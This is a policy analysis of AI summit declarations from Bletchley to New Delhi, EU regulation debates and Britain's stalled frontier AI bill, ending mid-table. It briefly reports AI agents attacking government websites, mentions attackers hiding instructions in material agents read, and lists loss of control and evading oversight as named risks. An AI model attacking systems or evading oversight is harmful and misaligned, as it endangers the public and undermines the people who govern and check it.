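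According to heise online's *Draghi competition report*, Draghi considered the ambitions behind the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, praiseworthy in principle, but he criticized the laws' complexity and the risk of overlaps between them. The European Commission adopted the same reasoning in November 2025, when it proposed to simplify its rules on AI, data and cybersecurity. The Commission promised savings for business in *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) and explained how it arrived at them in *Digital package*. By then, Draghi had added further figures in a speech, published as *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025).

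| Figure | Who gave it | What it can show about the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks | Draghi, 2024 | Little, as it counts digital rules of every kind |
| 6% of global funding for AI start-ups goes to the EU, 61% to the US and 17% to China | Draghi, 2024 | Little, as none of the Act's duties yet applied |
| In 2024 the US produced 40 large foundation models, China 15 and the EU 3 | Draghi, 2025 | Little, for the same reason |
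| The GDPR raised the cost of data for EU firms by about 20% compared with American ones | Draghi, 2025 | Nothing directly, as it concerns privacy law |
| Up to €5 billion in administrative savings by 2029 | European Commission, 2025 | A one-off saving from changes to data, AI and cybersecurity law combined |
| Up to €150 billion in savings a year | European Commission, 2025 | Nothing, as it assumes that every company adopts a digital "business wallet" |

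None of these figures isolates the effect of AI regulation. Draghi's report gives other explanations for Europe's weakness, including a fragmented single market, research that universities fail to commercialise, and public research money spread over too many fields. In his speech he added that industrial electricity cost more than twice as much in Europe as in the United States. He also put Europe's investment needs at nearly €1,200 billion a year. Simplification may be worth doing, but the whole €5 billion saving would cover less than half of one per cent of one year's needs.

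The complaint about overlap is more convincing. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament's industry committee, examined the AI Act alongside nine other EU laws and frameworks. It concluded that each law was well targeted but that together they created significant complexity. A small company that makes hiring software, for example, may have to satisfy several of them at once.

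It is much less clear that this applies to frontier developers. In 2024 Draghi singled out the AI Act's extra duties for models trained above a set amount of computation, noting that some leading models already exceeded it. But the threshold was meant to cover leading models. Belfield argues that such thresholds affect only a few very large companies, once or twice a year, and that compliance costs them a small fraction of what they spend on development. He expected the threshold to rise over time so that it would still affect only a few.

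Draghi's criticism had shifted by September 2025. He said that the first AI Act rules had "landed without major complications" and that codes of practice, signed by most major developers, had clarified responsibilities. He asked for a pause only in the next stage, the rules on high-risk systems, which have little to do with the concerns raised at Bletchley. He barely discussed severe risks, so he should not be counted as an opponent of work on them.

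One sentence of Draghi's speech does bear on frontier safety. He wanted enforcement to rest on assessment after the event, "judging models by their real-world capabilities and demonstrated risks". This is sensible for a flawed recruitment tool, since a regulator can correct the fault and compensate the applicants. But Belfield points out that people often discover what the most capable models can do only after a company has trained or even released them. He concedes that regulating by capabilities would be more direct, but uses computation as a stand-in because governments can measure it in advance. His position is close to Draghi's if "real-world capabilities" includes what testers find before release, but not if it means waiting for somebody to misuse the model.

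### Present harms and open models

Other critics thought the early summits had defined safety too narrowly. *After the Summit* (2023) quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, as reporting that many people in industry, academia and civil society had rejected Bletchley's focus as "overly narrow". These critics wanted governments to address harms that were already occurring, such as discrimination and disinformation. Computer Weekly describes critics who asked for mandatory safety commitments from companies, tests of how AI systems affect people in real institutions, and a say for workers and the public. They were asking for more regulation than governments had offered at Bletchley.

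The narrower focus had a reasonable defence. Regulators already had some power over discrimination in hiring or lending, but nobody had comparable authority over a frontier model. A new forum could do more good where there was least law, even if present harms affected more people.

Separately, supporters of open AI objected to the assumption that it is dangerous to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. During the preparations for Bletchley, more than 1,800 people signed a letter calling openness "an antidote not a poison". Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, and Columbia University coordinated the letter. In November 2024 they brought more than 45 specialists to San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, and the results informed parts of the Paris summit.

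François, Péran and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that if a developer publishes a model, outsiders can examine its inner workings, repair its faults, and adapt its safeguards to languages and cultures the developer neglected. They also argue that safety depends on the whole system at least as much as on the model, and that new uses of AI appear so quickly that safety tools struggle to keep up. Their example is speech-to-text software that doctors use to record consultations, which has inserted racial commentary and imaginary treatments into patients' records. A government laboratory would not have found these errors by testing the underlying model for help with bioweapons.

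The participants counted deliberate misuse such as bioterrorism among the harms they considered, so they did not dismiss severe risks. They also acknowledged what open developers lacked, including multilingual safety tests and good defences against attackers who hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Several worked for companies that release open models, such as Meta and Mistral, and so had a commercial interest in the conclusion.

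Nobody can take back a model's weights once they are published. François and colleagues rely on an analogy with cybersecurity, where experts generally agree that sharing tools helps defenders more than attackers. But a software company can patch a security hole within days of learning about it, and there is no such patch for a new pathogen. The analogy works well for most models and most harms, but it works worst for the few dangers that prompted the Bletchley summit. François and colleagues also report that open models perform nearly as well as the leading closed ones, which makes the problem more urgent.

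### Quarrels among the critics

The campaigners soon found that a broader agenda did not necessarily include their concerns. Birhane, in *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, welcomed the wider participation and choice of topics at Paris but thought the summit had overlooked corporate power, market concentration, state surveillance and military AI. Birhane evidently expected more on market concentration than the Paris statement's call to avoid it, which the eTrade for all commentary praised.

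Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, was harsher about the New Delhi declaration. In Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), she dismissed it as "another round of generic voluntary promises". The United States had refused to sign at Paris, and she thought its endorsement this time showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved, not one that meaningfully protects the public". The hosts had presented wide participation as a correction to Bletchley's exclusiveness, but Kak took the wide endorsement as evidence that the declaration required nothing of anyone powerful.

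Her inference is questionable, since wide endorsement does not by itself show that industry approved of a text. The United States and China had both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration as well. The Brookings researchers read the American signature as a possible sign that Washington will accept voluntary cooperation while rejecting binding international rules. Stuart Russell, who had condemned the Paris draft, was milder than Kak this time. He called the New Delhi commitments "not completely inconsequential" and urged countries to develop them into binding law. He and Kak seem to agree on the need for binding law, although he worries mainly about catastrophe and she about corporate power.

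Both of them were asking for the opposite of what Draghi wanted. The high-risk rules he asked to pause came closer than anything else in EU law to what critics concerned with present harms had demanded. The EU postponed those rules, while its duties for new frontier models took effect on schedule in August 2025. In Europe, at least, the change of agenda first hurt those who had complained that Bletchley ignored present harms.

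## How the summit declarations changed from Bletchley to New Delhi

The summit declarations are short enough to check whether they moved steadily away from safety, as people on both sides of this argument tend to assume. The UK government published the Bletchley text and, in *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders' text from Seoul. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the Paris statement with its signatories, and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) did the same for New Delhi.

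At Seoul, leaders and ministers agreed different texts a day apart. The leaders' declaration is the natural counterpart to those from the other three summits, but the ministers' text contains most of what the summit produced on severe risks. The table therefore also includes the ministers' text where it went further.

| Question | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
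|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks do governments name? | Misuse, loss of control, cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation, bias, privacy | Leaders: a "broad range of risks". Ministers: chemical and biological weapons, evading oversight | "Information integrity", market concentration, inequality | None; only "potential security aspects" |
| Does loss of control appear? | Yes, as "unintended issues of control" | Leaders: no. Ministers: yes | No | No |
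| Does catastrophic harm appear? | Yes, "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Leaders: no. Ministers: severe risks | No | No |
| What do states promise on safety? | A shared understanding of risks and "respective risk-based policies" | Leaders: to support safety institutes. Ministers: to work on risk thresholds | To "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" | Nothing; they "recognize the importance of security in AI systems" |
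| What do companies promise? | Nothing in the text; governments assign them a "particularly strong responsibility" | Safety frameworks, in a separate document that leaders "note" | Nothing new; governments "note the voluntary commitments" from Seoul | Usage data and tests in more languages, in a separate document |
| What follow-up do governments set? | A meeting in 2024 | The French summit, with threshold proposals ready beforehand | A list of other conferences | "Continued cooperation", with no date |
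| Who signed? | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency |

Severe risks disappeared abruptly from the summit declarations. Governments were most specific about these risks in the ministers' statement at Seoul, then left them out of the Paris statement nine months later. The New Delhi declaration went slightly further by not mentioning any earlier summit, whereas the Paris statement had commended the work done at Bletchley and Seoul.

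In other respects, the declarations changed less than the critics imply. None of the four texts contains an enforceable duty. The Bletchley Declaration already covered access and development before the French and Indian summits. It opened with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and included help for developing countries.

### Counting the words

A count of selected words shows a similar pattern. It covers the body of each text and its section headings, and includes plurals and compounds such as "risk-based". For Seoul, it uses the leaders' declaration.

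| Word | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Risk | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Innovation | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Governance | 1 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Access | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Voluntary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The use of "innovation" changes little across the declarations, which counts against the view that talk of innovation pushed safety out. The bigger changes come at New Delhi, where "access" appears and "governance" disappears.

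These counts are not strictly comparable, because the Bletchley text is the longest of the four. Two of the four uses of "safety" in the Paris text refer to the earlier summits. Governments can also deal with a subject under another name, and by 2026 some of them, including Britain, preferred "security" to "safety". The New Delhi declaration does have a section called "Secure and Trusted AI", but the signatories wrote there only that deepening their understanding of security "remains important", and they described no dangers. Word counts also don't measure how binding a declaration is. The Bletchley text mentions risk 18 times but did not oblige any government to act.

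### Paris, February 2025

France, with India as co-chair, organised its summit around five tracks: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under the trust track. The final statement likewise included safety within one of its six priorities, that AI should be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy".

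The summit's concrete results were on other subjects. Governments announced a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs and discussed AI's energy use at a summit for the first time. According to Climate Action, the International Energy Agency planned to open an observatory on energy and data centres that April. Nine countries founded the public-interest platform that became Current AI. The Élysée's copy of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists them as Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia.

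A governance working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups had met for seven months before the summit. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, describes the aim as a "cartography" of the field, covering everything from technical standards to ethics guidelines, with safety frameworks as one item. Such a map is useful when dozens of initiatives overlap, but it is very different from the work on severe risks that ministers had planned at Seoul.

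Investment got more attention than any of this. Macron's €109 billion plan for France was private money, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*, and Ursula von der Leyen presented a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI across Europe. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* treats the summit as the moment when France and the EU turned from strict regulation towards competing with the United States and China. Macron's speech partly supports that reading. CSIS noted that he defined the European model by intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children, and left out the fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness that the European Commission had stressed since 2020. But he also called for "rules" and a "framework of trust", so he had not given up on regulation entirely.

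### What became of the promise on thresholds

Ministers at Seoul planned proposals on risk thresholds, but neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions thresholds. Governments never announced that they were dropping the idea.

Newcomers to the summits don't explain why the Paris statement left out the promise on thresholds either. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2024) lists both France and India, the co-chairs in Paris, as signatories. Of the 27 countries that had made the promise, 21 signed the Paris statement without it. The other six were Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United States. Neither Britain nor the United States gave the missing thresholds as a reason for refusing.

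Nine months was a short time to agree on how much danger is too much, particularly when nobody could measure the danger well, and both Britain and the United States changed government in the meantime. But ministers had promised only to develop proposals for consideration. They could have met such a weak promise with a progress report or a list of their disagreements.

Risk thresholds remained only in the commitments companies made at Seoul, so within the summit process the firms taking the risk continued to decide how much of it was acceptable.

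### Why Washington and London refused to sign in Paris

Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the Trump administration, then three weeks old, did not immediately explain its refusal to sign the statement. JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech, but the statement contained no proposals for regulation. The law firm Pinsent Masons thought the precise reasons were unclear, but noted that parts of the text conflicted with the new administration's direction.

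The Paris statement contained so little about safety that other passages are more likely to have been the obstacle. The signatories wrote of gender equality, sustainability "for people and the planet", and coordination in "international governance", and they reaffirmed their commitment to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance at the United Nations. A year later in New Delhi, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios objected to most of these. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" and accused the UN dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". His remarks came after the Paris summit, but they closely match the text of its statement.

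The British prime minister's office told reporters that it could not agree to every part of the declaration, according to The Wire. In HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, a spokesperson complained that the declaration gave too little practical clarity on global governance. The government also wanted more on national security. Keir Starmer's spokesperson told Reuters that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest".

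Taken at face value, Britain's complaint was that the statement was too weak, which is close to what critics such as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh were saying. Yet Britain then signed the New Delhi declaration, which contains nothing on global governance and only a vague passage on security. Either ministers had lowered their standards within a year or their stated reasons were incomplete. Britain and the United States both refused to sign the earlier statement and both signed the New Delhi declaration. This fits a British wish to stay close to Washington, although two summits are too few to establish it.

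### New Delhi, February 2026

The Indian government built its declaration around seven pillars, which it called *chakras*. Each comes with at least one initiative that countries can choose to join or use.

| Pillar | Initiative | How governments refer to it |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | A charter on spreading access to basic AI resources | "Take note" |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI from one region to another | "Take note" |
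| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, with a guidance note | "Recognize the development" |
| Science | A network of institutions that use AI in research | "Take note" |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge about adoption | "Take note" |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a guide to workforce development | "Take note" |
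| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for energy-efficient AI and a guide to infrastructure | "Recognize" the principles, "take note" of the guide |

In diplomatic drafting, to "take note" of something is to acknowledge it without approving or adopting it. The signatories did not commit even to the voluntary initiatives. The Trusted AI Commons is the closest to the 2023–24 safety agenda, and it could help countries without a testing laboratory. How much it helps with severe risks will depend on whether anyone contributes tests for them.

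Companies made separate pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced on 19 February. Indian firms joined the leading frontier developers, according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026). The companies promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, so that governments can see how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity, and to strengthen testing in languages and cultures that developers have neglected (Nolan, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reports that companies and governments will build test sets for this together, while each keeps "flexibility" over its tools and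 methods.

Both are worthwhile, and the first could give governments evidence on employment that they badly lack. But they address different issues from the Seoul commitments. At Seoul, developers promised to hold back models they could not make safe, whereas nothing in the New Delhi commitments could stop a release. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) found no overt mention in the New Delhi commitments of the earlier summits' work on risk.

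Delegates were still interested in safety. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed dangers from child safety to loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it reached the official outcome. Sam Altman of OpenAI said from the stage that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. The gap between what participants said and what governments signed was probably wider in New Delhi than at any earlier summit.

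As in Paris, the hosts could cite promised investment. Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment in Indian AI and advanced technology within two years. The two largest pledges that Nolan lists are $110 billion from Reliance over seven years and $100 billion from Adani by 2035, so most of that money may arrive well after Vaishnaw's two-year window.

### Why the United States signed this time

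American officials do not appear to have said publicly why the United States signed. The day before India released the declaration, Kratsios told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI" and warned countries against joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic". He welcomed the change in the summits' titles from safety to action to impact, but doubted it was much more than cosmetic.

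Most of what Washington had reason to dislike in the Paris statement is missing from the New Delhi declaration. The declaration does not contain the words "governance", "human rights" or "gender", and it discusses energy in terms of efficiency, without mentioning the planet. Governments instead included the phrases "respecting national sovereignty" and "industry-led voluntary measures". MeriTalk, an American outlet that covers government technology, also saw this wording as matching the Trump administration's positions.

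The United States also had diplomatic reasons to sign. Nolan reports that India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains, during the summit. The two countries also signed a bilateral declaration promising an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to the South African broadcaster eNCA. Kratsios had also come to promote American AI exports, with new financing for developing countries that buy them. Refusing to sign the host's declaration would have been a poor start to that effort, and the United States gave up nothing by signing.

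The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that officials circulated in Brussels on 10 February, is almost identical to the final version, so any concessions to Washington came before that date. India delayed the release by a day to collect more signatures, but nobody weakened the text during the delay. The draft was already labelled "revised", so there was at least one earlier version, and comparing the two would show whether India had removed anything.

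### How many countries signed

News reports give different totals for both summits. For Paris, The Brussels Times reports 58 countries, Climate Action and The Wire report 61, and HRD reports 64 signatories of all kinds. The list from the Prime Minister of Canada has 58 countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. The Élysée's list from the final day also numbers 58 countries, but it includes Estonia twice and omits Cambodia, so the corrected total is still 58. It also lists 15 organisations, including UNESCO, the French university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face. The Élysée had said that more might join after the event, which could explain the reports of 61, but neither official list has 61 countries.

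The New Delhi totals differ because countries kept signing. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) breaks down the 88 signatories first announced into 86 countries and two organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91, according to the Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). India's Ministry of External Affairs now lists 92: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

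### Wider agreement or weaker text

Ninety countries signed in New Delhi, more than three times as many as at Bletchley, partly because Britain had invited only about 30. The Indian hosts presented the larger total as a sign of global consensus, but following the same countries from one summit to the next gives a fairer comparison. Of the 28 that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, 22 signed in Paris and 26 in New Delhi (all but Nigeria and Türkiye).

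Paris and New Delhi are easier to compare because both hosts invited most of the world. Fifty-one countries signed both texts, seven signed only in Paris, including South Africa and Thailand, and 39 signed only in New Delhi. Most of those 39 are developing countries, such as Bangladesh, Bolivia, Ethiopia and Tanzania, and their signatures are the best evidence for a broader consensus. Affordable access could give a government a reason to sign even if it had never had a reason to sign a text about frontier models. Nidhi Singh (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the New Delhi summit established development and the spread of AI as legitimate aims of international cooperation, no longer "secondary concerns" to take up after safety.

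That explanation fits the other signatories less well. Russia and Ukraine both signed, as did Iran, Israel and the United States. China also signed, although Perrigo found it "all but absent" from the summit, which coincided with Chinese New Year. Governments that disagree this much can most easily sign the same text when it requires nothing of them. Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House told Perrigo that full global consensus on how to govern AI was "a far cry from reality".

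Weak wording on safety cannot fully explain why the United States signed in New Delhi, because the Paris statement was nearly as weak and the United States refused to sign it. The removal of governance and of the social and environmental language seems to have been what mattered to Washington. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had called in Paris for "governance and standards" to manage AI's risks, so the Indian government either changed its mind within a year or gave up the point to get more signatories.

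Even the agreement on access is untested. Governments recognised the importance of making AI resources affordable, but none promised money or computing power. Nolan reports that the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. If the consensus were deep, the countries that hold those resources would probably have offered some on shared terms, but Kratsios instead offered to finance purchases of American technology.

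For severe risks, which countries sign matters more than how many. Anton Leicht, also of the Carnegie Endowment, pointed out to Perrigo that companies build frontier systems in the United States, to a small extent in China, and "basically nowhere else". Only two of the four declarations, Bletchley and New Delhi, were signed by both governments, and of those two, only Bletchley mentions severe risks.

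## What two changes of leadership did to frontier AI law in Britain

Summit declarations are not binding, so a government that left severe risks out of one could still address them in its own law. In mid-2024 Britain looked likely to do so. Labour had promised a law for frontier developers, and on 4 July it won a large majority. By December 2026 Britain had its second Labour prime minister since the election, and ministers had still not introduced the bill.

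### The short bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The pledge took up half a sentence in a document that put economic growth first, but it went further than Rishi Sunak's government, which had put off such a law.

The new government softened the pledge within two weeks. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws, ministers promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. They announced about 40 bills that day. None was an AI bill, but two years later ministers would use one of them, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, to seek some powers over AI.

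Peter Kyle, now technology secretary, was more definite in early November, when he told a Financial Times conference that the government would legislate in 2025. The law would make the companies' voluntary agreements binding and give AISI, the government's testing institute, more independence from ministers.

The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had originally planned to publish a short bill within months of taking office. The bill would have required companies to hand over their large models to AISI for testing, so AISI would no longer have depended on their goodwill, as it had since Bletchley.

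The plan was still modest. If a test shows that a model is dangerous, the government needs some power to act on the result. Reports of the short bill described a duty to submit models but no power to stop their release.

### From a short bill to no bill

On 13 January 2025 Keir Starmer, the prime minister, launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped Sunak organise the Bletchley summit. The government agreed to take forward all 50 of Clifford's recommendations. He wanted Britain to expand its public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, set up zones where data centres could get planning permission and electricity faster, and use AI much more widely in public services. Regulators would have to publish an annual account of how they had enabled growth and innovation through AI.

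Clifford's plan also backed safety work, recommending that the government keep supporting AISI. But Starmer said at the launch that Britain would "test and understand AI before we regulate it". This was close to Sunak's position, which Kyle had attacked in opposition. It was also an odd reason to hold back the short bill, because the bill's main purpose was to ensure that AISI could test the models.

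Six weeks later the Guardian reported that the bill, which ministers had hoped to publish before Christmas 2024, would not appear before the summer. Labour sources told the paper that Donald Trump's election had prompted a rethink and that there were still no firm proposals. Ministers worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies, and they wanted to stay in step with the new administration. In the same month, February 2025, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement. The Labour sources were anonymous, so their account is weaker evidence than a ministerial statement, but a minister could hardly have cited fear of the American reaction in public.

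The AI bill then became caught up in a dispute over copyright. In December 2024 the government had proposed to let AI companies train their models on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Musicians, authors and newspapers objected, and the House of Lords repeatedly amended a separate bill on data to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted work they had used. In June 2025 ministers got the data bill through, with a requirement that they report on copyright and AI within nine months. That month the Guardian reported that Kyle had dropped the short bill for a "comprehensive" one, covering copyright as well as safety, in the next session of Parliament. Sources thought the session might not begin until May 2026.

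Replacing the short bill with a comprehensive one delayed legislation again and also made safety testing depend on settling an unrelated dispute between the technology and creative industries. Any settlement would anger one of them. The short bill would have affected a handful of companies, several of which had already promised to do much of what it required.

In September 2025 Starmer moved Kyle to the business department and gave the technology department to Liz Kendall. Kanishka Narayan, who had entered Parliament only in 2024, became the junior minister for AI on 7 September, according to a hearing transcript from the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Kendall's best-known AI proposal that autumn was for "AI Growth Labs", where companies could try out products while the government temporarily relaxed some rules. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which opened the new session, included no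 AI bill, short or comprehensive.

### A stricter promise and no law

Sunak had declined to legislate on frontier AI, and the party that defeated him had promised to. The British record therefore does not fit accounts of political change and AI safety, which often assume that a government that cared about safety lost power to one that cared less. Someone who knew only the manifestos and the election result would have predicted a stricter law by 2026.

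The four reasons ministers and their colleagues gave explain different parts of what happened. Copyright can explain the slow progress of the comprehensive bill, but the short bill did not cover copyright and had already missed its date. The changes of minister came after both delays, but they may have made it easier to leave the bill out of the 2026 King's Speech, since neither Kendall nor Narayan had made the original promise.

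Growth is a more complicated reason. Labour had put growth first in the same manifesto that promised binding regulation, so in mid-2024 the party evidently saw no conflict between the two. By early 2025 ministers had come to think a law might drive companies away. Trump was elected in between, and his election fits the timing of the first delay better than anything else does. Kyle made his promise to the Financial Times conference in the week of the American election, probably too soon for the government to have reconsidered.

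Labour may also have found the law harder to draft than it expected, since opposition parties can promise a law without drafting it. Ministers reportedly had no firm proposals after seven months in office, which supports this explanation a little. But the bill they had in mind was fairly simple, and they responded to the difficulty by planning a much larger one.

### Burnham's government

Andy Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, replaced Starmer on 20 July 2026. There was no general election, so Labour's manifesto pledge formally remained in place. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, noted that Burnham's stated priorities were the cost of living, regional power and social care, whereas Starmer had repeatedly tied economic growth to AI. One might therefore have expected the fear of losing AI investment to have less influence under Burnham.

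Burnham abolished the technology department and divided its work among others. On 11 September, ministers admitted that parts of that work still had no department, according to *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026). Narayan worked from the Cabinet Office. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, took on science and innovation, and Lisa Nandy's culture department took on digital policy. Patrick Vallance chaired a new AI Taskforce that reported directly to the prime minister. A frontier AI bill would have concerned most of these people, and it was unclear which of them would have had to write it.

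Narayan did gain status when Burnham gave him a seat in Cabinet, which he described as a sign that Britain took AI seriously. He was also under more pressure than his predecessors. In September and October, news organisations reported that AI agents built by American companies had attacked government websites in Australia, the United States and Canada. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had publicly resigned, saying AI companies were failing to act responsibly.

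At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan argued that Britain did not need a new law (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could surpass human control, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build one and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He would therefore not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

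John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, thought Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains a model on unlicensed work in Britain may face a civil claim from the owners, but that is not a ban on training. The larger weakness is that this kind of copyright law applies only to training in Britain. When Getty Images sued the British company Stability AI, it had to drop its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had happened there. A model trained in California can reach British users without raising the issue, and those are the models people were worried about.

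### Narayan's October speech

Narayan sounded more willing to legislate when he spoke at Imperial College London on 12 October. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to "use every power at our disposal" and to "legislate wherever necessary". He warned that many of the problems extended beyond Britain's borders, and that Britain could not be "an isolated island" because of the spread of openly distributed models.

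He began with the factory inspectors of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, he said, but they achieved little until the state appointed four inspectors to enforce them. He took this as a reason to build expert institutions such as AISI as well as passing laws. The history supports him on that point, but it also supports his critics, because the inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills and AISI, despite its experts, had no comparable right.

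In the written statement he made to Parliament the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), he described what the government would actually do:

- Officials would extend a programme that used frontier AI to find security flaws in government software. Two pilots had found and addressed 1,352 of them across 18 departments.
- They would draw up plans for responding to incidents in which AI agents caused serious harm.
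- They would explore how British expertise in hardware could help to verify what developers said about their systems.
- Ministers would consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with loss of control and AI-enabled attacks, including ways to report near misses.

Most of these measures prepare the country for the consequences of dangerous AI and place no duty on the companies that build it. Narayan only appealed to those companies. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), he told them to listen when their own scientists warned of serious dangers, and said "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised almost exactly that in May 2024. When Narayan, a Cabinet minister, asked for it again more than two years later, he still had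 no means of enforcing it.

### The clause in the cyber security bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was the only part of the October package that could lead to legal powers over developers. Ministers introduced it in November 2025 as an ordinary cyber security bill, to update Britain's rules for protecting the computer systems behind essential services such as energy, water and health. They wanted to extend the rules to data centres and large IT providers, and to let regulators designate "critical suppliers" whose failure could seriously disrupt an essential service.

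Ministers had been considering additions to the cyber bill since at least the late summer. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. On 19 October, a week after Narayan's speech, the government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment was meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. Ministers would set the details in secondary legislation after consulting industry.

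Smith (2026), a critic of the clause, argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it could reach much further. On this reading, if an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, or a product built on one, the model and its developer may count as a critical supplier, wherever in the world the developer is. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems or require it to test them, and impose sanctions if it refused.

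These accounts are compatible, because a clause that leaves the details to later regulations can be narrow or broad depending on what ministers write in them. If Smith is right about the outer limit, Britain was seeking its first statutory power to test a foreign company's frontier model. The clause would still be quite different from the short bill of 2024, which would have required companies to submit models based on their size and power. It would cover only models used in an essential service, so a very dangerous model that no power station or hospital used might not be covered at all. It would also be weaker than the bill because ministers could choose whether to use the power, while the bill's duty would always have applied to companies.

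Others in the Lords wanted to go further. A list of amendments published by UK Parliament includes a proposal by Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, for a new section called "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers". The section would have given AISI itself the authority it lacked, although it too left some of the substance to regulations.

Smith complains that the government tabled its clause at the last stage at which peers could make substantial changes, so that one day, 26 October, was likely to be Parliament's only real chance to examine it. The objection is fair, and supporters of regulation have reason to share it, because the country's first law on frontier models was on course to be a late addition to a bill on another subject. If the government had introduced the bill it promised in 2024, both houses could have debated its scope in the normal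 way.

### Ten gaps

On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which examines the work of Reynolds's department, called for an AI safety law and a regulator. Its eleven MPs come from three parties, and seven of them are Labour, including the chair, Liam Byrne. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised AISI but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act "when public and company safety assessments differ".

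The last of these is the least familiar and perhaps the most important. Who has the final decision matters little as long as AISI and a developer agree about a model, but if AISI thinks a model is too dangerous to release and the developer does not, the developer can release it anyway.

The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Comparing them with what ministers had offered in September and October shows how much of the 2024 promise was still missing.

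| Gap identified by the committee | What ministers had offered by the end of October 2026 |
|---|---|
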